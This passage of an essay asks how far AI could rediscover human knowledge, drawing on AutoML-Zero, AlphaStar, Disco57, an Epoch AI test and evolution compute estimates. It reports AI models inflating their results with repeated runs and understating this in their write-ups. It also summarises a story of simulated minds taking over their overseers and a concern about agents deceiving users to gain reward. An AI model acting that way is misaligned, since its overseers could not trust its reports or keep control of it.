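| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, with the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

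Without the archive, the system gained 3 percentage points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, largely because it couldn't undo a bad change. Always returning to the best agent recovered 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench. The other 10.3 points seem to come from keeping a variety of agents, including mediocre ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents, and a system that kept only the top scorers would have discarded them.

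An agent's score is evidently an imperfect guide to what it might lead to. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that therefore considers how well an agent's descendants perform. This is a practical reason to keep old material before anyone knows what it is good for, at least when it takes up as little space as a few dozen small programs.

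The archive contained the system's own earlier attempts, though, not human works. The language model behind the agents had learned from human text and stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of losing that inheritance.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, kept earlier versions of itself as opponents. A program that practices only against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. It might learn to beat an early rush with strong defenses, then learn to beat strong defenses by expanding its economy, and by then have forgotten how to survive a rush.

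Vinyals and colleagues prevented this by regularly saving frozen copies of their programs in a league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. The main programs played 35 percent of their games against current versions and 50 percent against past players, mostly the ones they found hardest to beat. The remaining 15 percent were against old opponents they could no longer beat and "exploiters", programs trained separately to find their weaknesses.

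In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured forgetting by recording each program's win rate against whichever of its past versions was hardest for it to beat. Over the course of training, this rate averaged 46 percent when programs practiced only against current versions and about 70 percent when they also practiced against past ones.

Programs that played only current opponents were almost as strong overall as those that played a mixture of current and past ones, with Elo ratings of 1,519 and 1,540. Most of the forgetting would therefore not have shown up in an ordinary rating. Programs that played only past versions did worse, at 1,143 and 1,273, so old opponents were useful alongside new ones but couldn't replace them.

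The league also needed playable copies of past players. Written descriptions of their strategies would have taken less space, but AlphaStar couldn't have practiced against a description. Similarly, an AI that wanted to test itself against human ingenuity might get more from a running brain emulation, or a living person, than from a book.

Old players did go out of date. One that joined the league on day 20 was among the hardest to exploit for about five days, until newer players completely outclassed it. AlphaStar's programs all started by imitating people, but playing against other programs kept them from forgetting. An AI that kept old material only for practice might have little use for human opponents once it had enough strong and varied opponents of its own.

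## Can machines rediscover what people already found?

If an AI dropped a piece of human knowledge and later needed it, it would have to rediscover it. Researchers can test how hard this is by withholding a discovery from a machine and seeing whether the machine arrives at it. The result depends heavily on what they supply instead. A machine given only the ingredients of a discovery will probably find it eventually, just as a cook who has only flour, water, yeast and an oven will probably make bread.

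### AutoML-Zero

People spent decades working out how to train neural networks. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) had a computer search for learning methods using little more than high-school mathematics.

Each candidate was a short program in three parts. Setup assigned the starting values, Predict turned an input into a guess, and Learn received the right answer and could change the program's memory. The full list of allowed operations had 65 entries, such as multiplying two numbers or taking a sine. Real and colleagues left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

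The search resembled selective breeding:

1. The computer started with a population of empty programs.
2. It drew a few at random, usually ten, and copied the one that performed best.
3. It made a random change to the copy, such as adding an instruction, rewriting a whole part or altering a constant.
4. The copy joined the population, the oldest program left it, and the cycle began again.

Trying programs purely at random would have been hopeless. Even for a trivial task, good programs can be as rare as one in 10^12, and a processor core testing 10,000 a second would take about three years to test that many. Breeding is faster because it keeps partial improvements that later changes can build on.

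In one experiment, the search found a 14-line program that carried out backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. This method works backward from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts the weights accordingly.

But the researchers had made it much easier to find. They labeled the practice data with "teacher" neural networks, so a neural network was exactly the right answer. They allowed only operations that such networks use, and they fixed the length of each part to match the known solution. Real and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of data and operations favored known algorithms.

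The search still had to invent the learning step. With data from one teacher, it wrote that teacher's weights into the program. It found a way to learn the weights only when the data came from many teachers with different weights, which no fixed set of numbers could match.

A second experiment removed most of this help. Programs could vary in length and use almost all the listed operations. They were trained on small pictures, for example to tell cats from ships. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, enough to test between 9 and 43 trillion programs at the speeds Real and colleagues give.

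The resulting programs beat a simple hand-designed neural network in 13 of 20 experiments. The best one classified 84.1 percent of new pictures correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for the hand-designed network. It used techniques people already knew, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from many stages of training.

People had still supplied the labeled pictures, the scoring and the three-part structure. Because the programs processed only one picture at a time, they couldn't discover methods that compare several. People also had to simplify the winning code and test parts of it before they understood why it worked.

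A third experiment gives better evidence that people and machines arrive at some of the same knowledge about learning. Real and colleagues started new searches from the neural network they had already evolved and varied the number of training examples. With only 80 examples, 8 of 30 searches added random noise inside the network, which resembles a well-known way to stop networks from memorizing their examples. None of the 30 searches with 800 examples did this.

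When training had to be quick, all 30 separate searches arrived at the same solution, which was to make large adjustments at first and smaller ones later. Only 3 of 30 did so when there was more time. Engineers had found this trick long before.

The researchers began this experiment with a working network because it saved time, which is also the usual reason for keeping an old discovery.

### A better learning rule

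Reinforcement learning needs a rule for how a program should change after it acts and receives a reward. Researchers have designed many such rules by hand, and most of the well-known ones use a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come, much as AlphaGo Zero's network forecast who would win. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to such basic ideas.

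Five years later, several of the same researchers reported a machine-discovered rule that beat the hand-designed ones. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a system with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a population of programs played games and changed after each stretch of play according to the current rule. In the outer loop, the system adjusted the rule so that programs using it would earn more reward.

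The first version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari video games. It scored 13.86 on those games, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). On the usual scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The score averages the middle half of the results, so a few extremely high scores can't dominate it.

The rule also worked in games that weren't used to discover it, including NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. A second version, Disco103, learned from a more varied set of environments and did better. The system had evidently found something useful about learning in general as well as about Atari.

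Under the new rule, programs learned to predict events a moderate time ahead, such as a large reward or a moment when they would be unsure what to do. Oh and colleagues consider these predictions new, so the machine did more than rediscover what people had already found.

This is probably the best evidence so far that an AI could design its own way of learning. But people still supplied the games, the rewards, the neural networks and the method of adjusting the rule. A computer could also score each rule automatically, so the system could try many bad rules quickly. AutoML-Zero had the same advantage. AI research in general is harder to score, and a single experiment can take hours on expensive chips.

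### Withholding one paper

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test that comes closer to ordinary research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a problem that people had recently made progress on. That progress was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

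Each model had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. It had 3,000 GPU-hours, the same as running one graphics processor for 125 days, but no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent after adjusting for time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

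Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. If chance typically moves a score about one point up or down, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own at all.

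The test gives a rough measure of how much work it saves to inherit an idea. A researcher can read about SDPO in an afternoon, but two leading models without the paper used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and found nothing comparable. The models had already learned from almost everything else published about machine learning, so an AI that had to rediscover the whole field would face a much larger task.

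Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better than their predecessors, and Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It also searched for the method's name in the code it had received. The newer models were more capable in general, but Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memory.

Having the idea still wasn't enough to match the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even though Epoch gave it the paper's full text. A paper evidently leaves out some of the skill needed to make its method work. This fits Hanson's point about implicit heritage, since an AI that kept every published paper but not the people who knew how to use them could still lose something valuable.

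This was a single test, and models are improving quickly. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes two other case studies, suggests that the difficulty is more general. AI agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but such tasks are only a narrow part of research. An AI would therefore probably recover a lost theorem, which it can check for itself, more easily than a lost way of choosing good experiments.

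### Models that stop in 1930

Developers can fairly easily withhold a single paper from a language model if the paper is new. To withhold an older discovery, they have to leave out everything people wrote afterward, because so many later books and articles mention it.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its training set contains 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court opinions. The K2-Horizon models were trained on about 85 times as much data, so talkie's failures don't necessarily mean that a model trained on that much would fail.

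Talkie predicts the future poorly. Its output calls a second world war unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Levine and colleagues also gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. This improbability rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

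Most of these events are path-dependent. Even an excellent historian in 1930 could not have worked out who would win the 1960 World Series, because the answer depended on accidents that hadn't happened yet.

Levine and colleagues used programming to test what models trained on pre-1931 text could and couldn't work out. They showed the models a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, and at least some of their programs worked.

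Nobody could work out Python's punctuation from books printed before 1931, so the models had to get it from the examples. The logic of a simple program is convergent, and people had been writing step-by-step procedures for centuries. But the examples also gave the models some of the logic, and in 100 attempts a model might succeed by slightly changing an example.

Levine and colleagues also want to know whether models like this can make discoveries. They suggest testing whether a model can come up with inventions that came after its training text, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. This test was still a plan when they released talkie in April 2026.

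Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder version: whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Talkie can't be used for this test because its training text includes 15 years of writing about the theory. The developers of a 1911 model would also have to remove later material that slipped in by accident, such as a modern preface to an old book.

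A model with a 1911 library would have far better materials than the model in Genewein and colleagues' thought experiment, which knows only the science that came before Newton. It could read about special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces and a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't explain. Einstein needed little more than this to develop general relativity. If the model failed, it would probably be because it couldn't think of the theory, rather than because it lacked evidence.

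### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim about rediscovery in "That Alien Message", a short story he posted in May 2008, seven months before Hanson described the AI that reinvents everything. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker is one bit of a message.

After about a month and a half, people have received roughly four million bits, which form a kind of picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By then, physicists have worked out that the first one probably shows objects in a five-dimensional universe, and the second picture fits their theory. Over the following ages, people learn that their own world is a simulation and that the aliens running it are rather slow. They work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to give access to their internet, and take over.

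The people in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He thought a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be taking general relativity seriously by the third frame, though it might not yet consider it the most likely theory. A summary of the story in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes a milder claim, that a large team of experts could deduce something like Galileo's account of gravity from one or two frames.

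Thinking of a theory is different from having evidence for it. For an apple that falls one meter, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by very roughly a nanometer. A pixel in a webcam image might cover a millimeter, a million times as much. The AI could think of general relativity because the mathematics is elegant, but the apple's fall would give it almost no reason to prefer that theory to Newton's.

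Even the superior minds in Yudkowsky's story inherit a great deal of knowledge and use somebody else's science. They already have calculus, cryptography, telescopes and universities before the first star flickers. Once they reach the aliens' internet, they read a few of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had.

### Too little thinking or too little evidence

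An AI might fail to rediscover something because it hasn't done enough computing or because it hasn't seen the right evidence. More computing can fix only the first problem.

Yudkowsky compared his imaginary scientists with an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives simpler ones more weight. Checking every program soon becomes impossible in practice as the programs get longer. There are about 10^30 different strings of 100 bits. If each were a possible program, a computer that checked a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. For 110-bit strings, it would need about 41 million years.

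A clever search can skip most of the possibilities, as AutoML-Zero's did. But getting more out of less data usually takes more thinking. In the story, the people's whole civilization spent ten years on each picture, and by the end they had lived through half a billion years while three days passed for the aliens.

Evidence sets a separate limit, which Yudkowsky accepted. On average, a yes-or-no observation can at best halve the range of possibilities. Even with unlimited computing power, choosing among a million equally likely theories therefore takes about 20 such observations, not counting any that are irrelevant to the question.

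In practice, four million relevant bits would be more than enough to identify a short set of physical laws. A machine might learn very little about psychology from them, because the same laws could produce many different kinds of mind.

The pre-Newton model would run into both limits. It could in principle invent calculus just by thinking, but it would probably need someone to experiment with wires and magnets to develop a theory of electromagnetism. Those experiments are easy to repeat, so an AI without the original notebooks could still recover the theory, given some time and equipment.

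Other observations can't be repeated. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses on clay tablets more than 2,000 years ago. Scientists use these records to work out how the Earth's rotation has changed, because the places where people saw a total eclipse depend on how far the planet had turned. An AI could re-derive the laws of orbital motion from new measurements, but it couldn't observe those eclipses again.

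## Ineffable Intelligence and the cost of repeating evolution

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo projects at DeepMind, is trying to build something close to the AI that Hanson described in 2008. He left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been on sabbatical for months and never formally returned.

In April the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). The investors included Google, Nvidia and a British government fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026).

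The government fund Sovereign AI (2026) describes the planned system as a "super learner" that discovers new knowledge from its own experience "rather than ours". The fund also writes of going beyond the limits of human-generated data. This is a weaker aim than doing without such data, because a system could first read every book in the British Library and still go beyond them.

The people who joined Silver include Junhyuk Oh, who led the research behind Disco57, the machine-discovered learning rule. Kahn takes this as a sign that Ineffable will use AI to speed up its own research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. As of early December 2026, Ineffable doesn't appear to have published any results, so the case for its approach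 still rests on argument and Silver's earlier work.

### The case against human data

Silver had made that argument a year earlier in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They predict that AI agents will learn mostly by acting and observing what happens, and that this experience will eventually dwarf the human data used in today's systems.

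Silver and Sutton think imitation alone probably can't take AI far past human ability. The best human text in fields such as mathematics and programming is running out, and no existing text contains a theorem nobody has thought of. Imitation also passes on mistakes. An AI that learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might have gone no further than Newtonian mechanics. People got past these ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton want AI to do the same.

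This is a good argument for adding experience, but a much weaker one for leaving out the text. A student who reads Newton and then does experiments can find out where Newton was wrong, and will probably do so sooner than one who has to invent calculus first.

Silver and Sutton's own main example combines human data with the program's own practice. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by practicing with a proof checker. The human proofs were only about 0.1 percent of the total, but the program learned from them first, when it could prove the least on its own.

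Sutton has long opposed building human knowledge into AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he reviews 70 years of research and concludes that general methods win in the long run if they can use ever more computing power (Sutton, 2019). In chess and Go, researchers spent years writing their own understanding into programs, but systems that relied on search and learning overtook them as computers got faster. Lenat's Cyc would be another example. Pretraining, however, is also a general method that improves with more computing power, and nobody types in the facts by hand. This history supports learning over hand-coding, but it doesn't settle what a system should learn from.

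Silver and Sutton also explain why most researchers turned away from learning by pure trial and error. Programs had mastered one simulator after another but never progressed from games with exact rules to open-ended real-world problems. Human text helped researchers overcome this limitation because it contains examples of many different tasks, but Ineffable needs another way to do so.

### What a simulator and a reward pass on

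If Ineffable trains its learner in a simulator, somebody has to write the simulator. A simulator of chemistry would contain equations that took people centuries to find, so a learner that worked out chemistry from it would be re-deriving knowledge that its builders had put into the simulator.

It could learn their mistakes too. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, programs played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls and movable boxes. Some learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over the walls, because the simulator let players push themselves even when they weren't on the ground.

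Silver and Sutton would rather connect agents to the real world through sensors, telescopes, robotic arms and ordinary computers. This avoids the simulator's errors, but they accept that waiting for physical trials may naturally slow self-improvement. People also made much of what an agent can reach through a computer, so an agent that explores the web on its own is still reading human text.

Rewards also pass on human knowledge, as OpenAI Five's did. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured results instead of an expert's opinion, so they would score a cake recipe after somebody eats the cake, not after a chef reads the recipe. Their suggested signals include distance and energy consumption, but also profit, exam results and likes. A learner rewarded for profit would have to deal with money, customers and contracts, so it would learn a good deal about human institutions.

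But a reward can't carry much detail. Suppose an agent had to learn Spanish only from its exam marks. A mark out of 100 carries at most about 6.7 bits of information. If the vocabulary holds 100,000 bits, the agent would need at least 15,000 exams to learn it. In practice it would listen to people speaking Spanish, which is learning from human data again. Silver and Sutton accept that experience and human data aren't opposites. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience.

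Somebody also has to decide what to reward. Silver and Sutton sketch a neural network that turns a user's request into a combination of measurements. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, then adjust the combination based on whether the user reports being satisfied. A small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of independent learning. But the network would probably have learned what people mean by "fitness" from people.

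In Hanson's terms, this reward is what the team tells its AI to love. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 that the plan leaves a serious technical problem unsolved. An agent that seeks high satisfaction scores can earn them by pleasing the user, but a sufficiently capable agent might earn more by deceiving the user or taking control of the scores. Silver and Sutton hope people could correct a bad reward step by step, before an AI that makes paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, but they concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

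### Animals don't start blank

Supporters of learning from experience often point to animals, which get by without reading. The main objection is that much of what animals can do is innate. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. No learning method could teach a colt to walk from scratch with so little practice.

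Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes. When researchers gave the pups of one species to foster mothers of another, the pups grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Humans rely on learning more than perhaps any other animal, but Zador thinks our learning also depends on structures present from birth. Like Yudkowsky, he uses the example of the hippocampus, where young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. He suggests that similar structures may help children learn language quickly.

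Zador therefore sees two loops, one inside the other. Evolution slowly adjusts the starting brain over many generations, and each animal then learns quickly during its own life. An artificial network that starts with random weights has to do the work of both. On this view, a program that needs millions of examples isn't necessarily a worse learner than a child, because the child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

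Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, applied this idea to language models in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calling pretraining a "crappy evolution". A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already prepared its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate text from the internet until reinforcement learning can work on it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits this description well, because it needed a pretrained model to start from.

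Karpathy thinks pretraining both fills a network with knowledge and teaches it how to think, and that the knowledge may even get in the way by encouraging the model to remember instead of reason. He would like to strip out much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", which he guessed might eventually need only about a billion parameters. If that works, an AI could need human culture during training and then function with very little of it stored in its parameters. It would presumably look up facts when it needed them, so somebody would still have to preserve the sources.

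### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to store. The genome therefore takes about six billion bits, or the 750 megabytes that Yudkowsky cited. A language model with 375 million parameters, tiny by current standards, takes up the same space at two bytes per parameter.

Zador compares the genome with the brain it has to build. A human brain has around 10^11 neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections, for a total of about 10^14. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is roughly 10^11. A complete wiring list would therefore need:

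10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, even if every base pair described the brain. (Zador rounds this up to at least a million.) The genome can't contain a wiring list, so it must contain rules for wiring. A single rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" could wire up any number of neurons, though it would wire every part of the brain the same way.

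Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful. With so little space, evolution has to favor general rules that work in many parts of the brain. The areas that handle sight and hearing, for example, are wired quite similarly.

The genome supports both sides of the argument. Animals inherit something that took an immense amount of trial and error to produce, but whatever a newborn brain inherits through its DNA would easily fit on a cheap memory stick. If a seed AI needs an equivalent, its designers might have to supply only a modest amount of information, much less than the terabytes of text used to train a language model.

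Information can be short and still be hard to find. A six-digit code for a safe takes about 20 bits to write down, but a thief without it may need up to a million attempts. The genome is also useless without a living cell that can read it, and the resulting brain develops inside a body that already fits the world it will live in.

### Counting evolution's operations

In a 2020 report that used biology to forecast AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to find an equivalent of the genome by repeating evolution. Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, multiplied the time since nervous systems appeared by the amount of computation that all nervous systems together performed each second.

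Most animals through history were small, so she based the second number on nematodes, which are tiny roundworms. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that each performed about 10,000 operations a second:

10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^25 operations per second

A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of roughly 3 × 10^41 operations. Cotra rounded this to 10^41.

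Time is the least uncertain factor. The first nervous systems probably appeared closer to 600 million years ago than a billion, but using 600 million years lowers the total only to about 2 × 10^41.

The number of animals is also reasonable for nematodes. A 2019 global survey in *Nature* put the number in the world's topsoil at about 4 × 10^20, and many more live in the sea. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them. If each connection passes on one signal a second and each signal counts as one operation, the worm performs about 7,000 operations a second, close to Cotra's figure. Simulating each neuron in more detail would take many more operations.

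Insects could raise the total considerably. If 10^19 insects are alive at once, with 100,000 neurons each, they have 10^24 neurons. At 1,000 operations per neuron per second, that is 10^27 operations a second, a hundred times Cotra's figure for all animals. Insects aren't our ancestors, but someone repeating evolution wouldn't know in advance which branch would lead to intelligence.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shows how wide the uncertainty is. It estimates that repeating the evolution of nervous systems in one year would take a computer between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. Cotra's figure lies toward the lower end of this range.

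Even the low end is far out of reach. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models, but the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest run of 2026 used a few times 10^27 operations. Cotra's figure is tens of trillions of times larger. A data center with a million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about three trillion years to perform that many.

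At a rough price of a dollar for 10^18 operations, all of Ineffable's $1.1 billion would buy about 10^27 operations, or one part in a hundred trillion of Cotra's total.

These estimates also leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Rivers, weather, predators and chemistry already existed in nature, but a computer would have to simulate them, or at least enough of them to reward the same abilities. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast, because she thought developers would probably find a method that needed less computation.

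### Was evolution lucky?

Even if evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error in 10^41 operations, engineers might need more to reproduce it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained why in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one in a trillion planets that have animals. Everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve intelligence would still live on a planet where it evolved, just as they would if it evolved on every planet. We can therefore infer little about the odds from our existence. If the odds are one in a trillion, an engineer who repeated evolution once would almost certainly get animals such as fish but no intelligent life, and would need a trillion repetitions on average, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10^41 to 10^53.

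Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that doesn't have this problem. Octopuses can solve puzzles, and their last common ancestor with us was probably a simple wormlike animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Crows are also clever, though their line separated from ours long before mammals had large brains. We would exist even if octopuses and crows weren't clever, so their intelligence is better evidence than our own that such abilities evolve fairly easily.

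No octopus or crow has developed science, so this evidence leaves open whether the last and most important step depended on luck. Shulman and Bostrom also show that the answer depends partly on how a person should reason from the fact of their own existence, which philosophers haven't settled. On one well-known approach, you should favor theories on which more observers like you exist, and so expect intelligence to evolve easily. The evolution estimate is probably still a useful guide to how much computation would be needed, but it isn't a firm upper limit.

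### Skipping evolution's waste

A designer doesn't need to copy evolution in detail, because evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Most selection acted on other traits, such as teeth, immune systems and the ability to digest grass. A mouse with a promising brain could die of an infection before it reproduced.

Each life also gives evolution very little information. An animal that starves at three may have made thousands of good decisions, but natural selection acts only on how many offspring it left. With backpropagation, by contrast, a network can learn something from every error. Zador himself expects that artificial evolution could be much faster than natural evolution.

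Engineers can also study the brains that evolution produced. Image-recognition networks were based partly on studies of the visual cortex, and reinforcement learning drew on research into how animals learn. Zador expects detailed maps of the brain's wiring to suggest better designs. This shortcut could save an enormous amount of computing, but it copies from the biological and mental layers of our heritage. A seed AI built this way would depend even more on the past than Hanson's description allows.

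Zador goes further and argues that only a machine built on the same principles as a brain could match human abilities. Language models have weakened this claim. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks were nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and they have since improved far beyond that with an architecture that isn't much like a brain's. But they learned from human text, so they don't refute his broader point that a capable mind has to inherit something.

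### Brains that had no teacher

Byrnes has the best reply to the idea that an AI must inherit human knowledge. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that human brains invented language, science and industry without copying them from anyone. So a learning algorithm that can create all this from nothing must exist, because our brains run one. Yudkowsky argues from the size of the genome that this algorithm must also be fairly compact.

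In Byrnes's account, the cortex and several other regions, which make up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, start out with almost no knowledge. Older parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate drives such as hunger and an interest in other people. He accepts that spiders and colts inherit a great deal, but doesn't think the powerful part of human intelligence consists of inherited skills. He expects researchers to discover the algorithm behind that part eventually, and thinks the resulting AI could need surprisingly little computing power.

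The arithmetic gives him some support. Cotra's report used 10^15 operations a second as a central estimate for the human brain. At that rate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. About 117 billion people have been born, according to the Population Reference Bureau. If each had lived to 32, a generous assumption, all human thought so far would come to roughly 10^35 operations.

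| What it covers | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^24 |
| Largest AI training run of 2026 (estimate) | a few times 10^27 |
| Every human brain that has ever lived | 10^35 |
| All nervous systems since they first evolved | 10^41 |

An AI with a brain's learning algorithm would avoid the last row. A company could already afford thousands of training runs as large as the first row. But a person of 32 has had parents, schools and books, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would still need someone to teach it. An AI that had to invent everything for itself would need a run closer in size to the third row, which is tens of millions of times larger than any training run so far.

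It could surely do better than our ancestors. Most of them spent their days finding or growing food, and people in different places kept inventing the same things. But nobody knows how much of the 10^35 an efficient learner could skip.

Byrnes's argument shows that a mind can in principle start without any human culture, which neither AlphaGo Zero nor any language model has shown. It doesn't show that Ineffable or anyone else is close to finding the algorithm, and researchers may have to study brains to find it. Humans, who had no outside teacher, also took around 300,000 years to get from the first *Homo sapiens* to the first steam engine, with each generation building on the last.

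## Human groups cut off from their culture

People have sometimes had to manage without the work of earlier generations. Explorers have run out of supplies in places where they lacked the local skills, and small communities have lost the only people who could make an important tool. These groups were a little like Hanson's people in the forest, but without improved brains. Their experiences show how much of what they lacked ordinary human intelligence can replace by itself, and how quickly.

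### Starving beside food

Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* describes the expedition, which had 27 camels, as one of the most expensive in the country's history. Burke, Wills and two companions nearly reached the north coast in February 1861. One of the four died on the way back. The other three reached their depot on Cooper Creek in April, about nine hours after the men waiting for them had left.

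Those men had buried enough food for a month. The explorers also ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, but the Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safe. According to the National Museum of Australia, Burke and Wills ate it raw. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* instead describes the explorers copying the local nardoo cakes without knowing they had to soak the seeds. Either way, they developed beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1, on top of severe malnutrition. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. John King, the third man, found the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party came in September.

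The chemistry of nardoo is convergent knowledge, since any good laboratory could work it out today. But the explorers had only weeks, and a meal of nardoo did no obvious harm on the day they ate it. The Yandruwandha didn't need to know about the enzyme because they could prepare the plant as their parents had. This is what Hanson meant by implicit heritage. A newcomer who copies only the steps that seem to have a purpose may leave out the one that makes the food safe.

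The explorers could also have asked the Yandruwandha, who had offered them food from the start. But Burke disliked depending on people he considered inferior, and he rudely refused some of the food. His death is therefore better evidence of the danger of rejecting inherited knowledge than of how long a determined person would take to rediscover it.

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) discusses a similar case in the Arctic. Sir John Franklin's two ships got stuck in the ice at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, in 1846. They carried three years' food and a large library. All the men eventually died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and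 then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin, who had well over a hundred men to feed, while Amundsen had six. But it shows that a good library is no help if it covers the wrong subjects. An AI that had read everything on the internet could have the same problem if it needed a skill that nobody had written down.

### The Polar Inuit

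In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. The survivors buried the dead with their possessions, as was the custom, so they lost the tools as well as the people who could make them.

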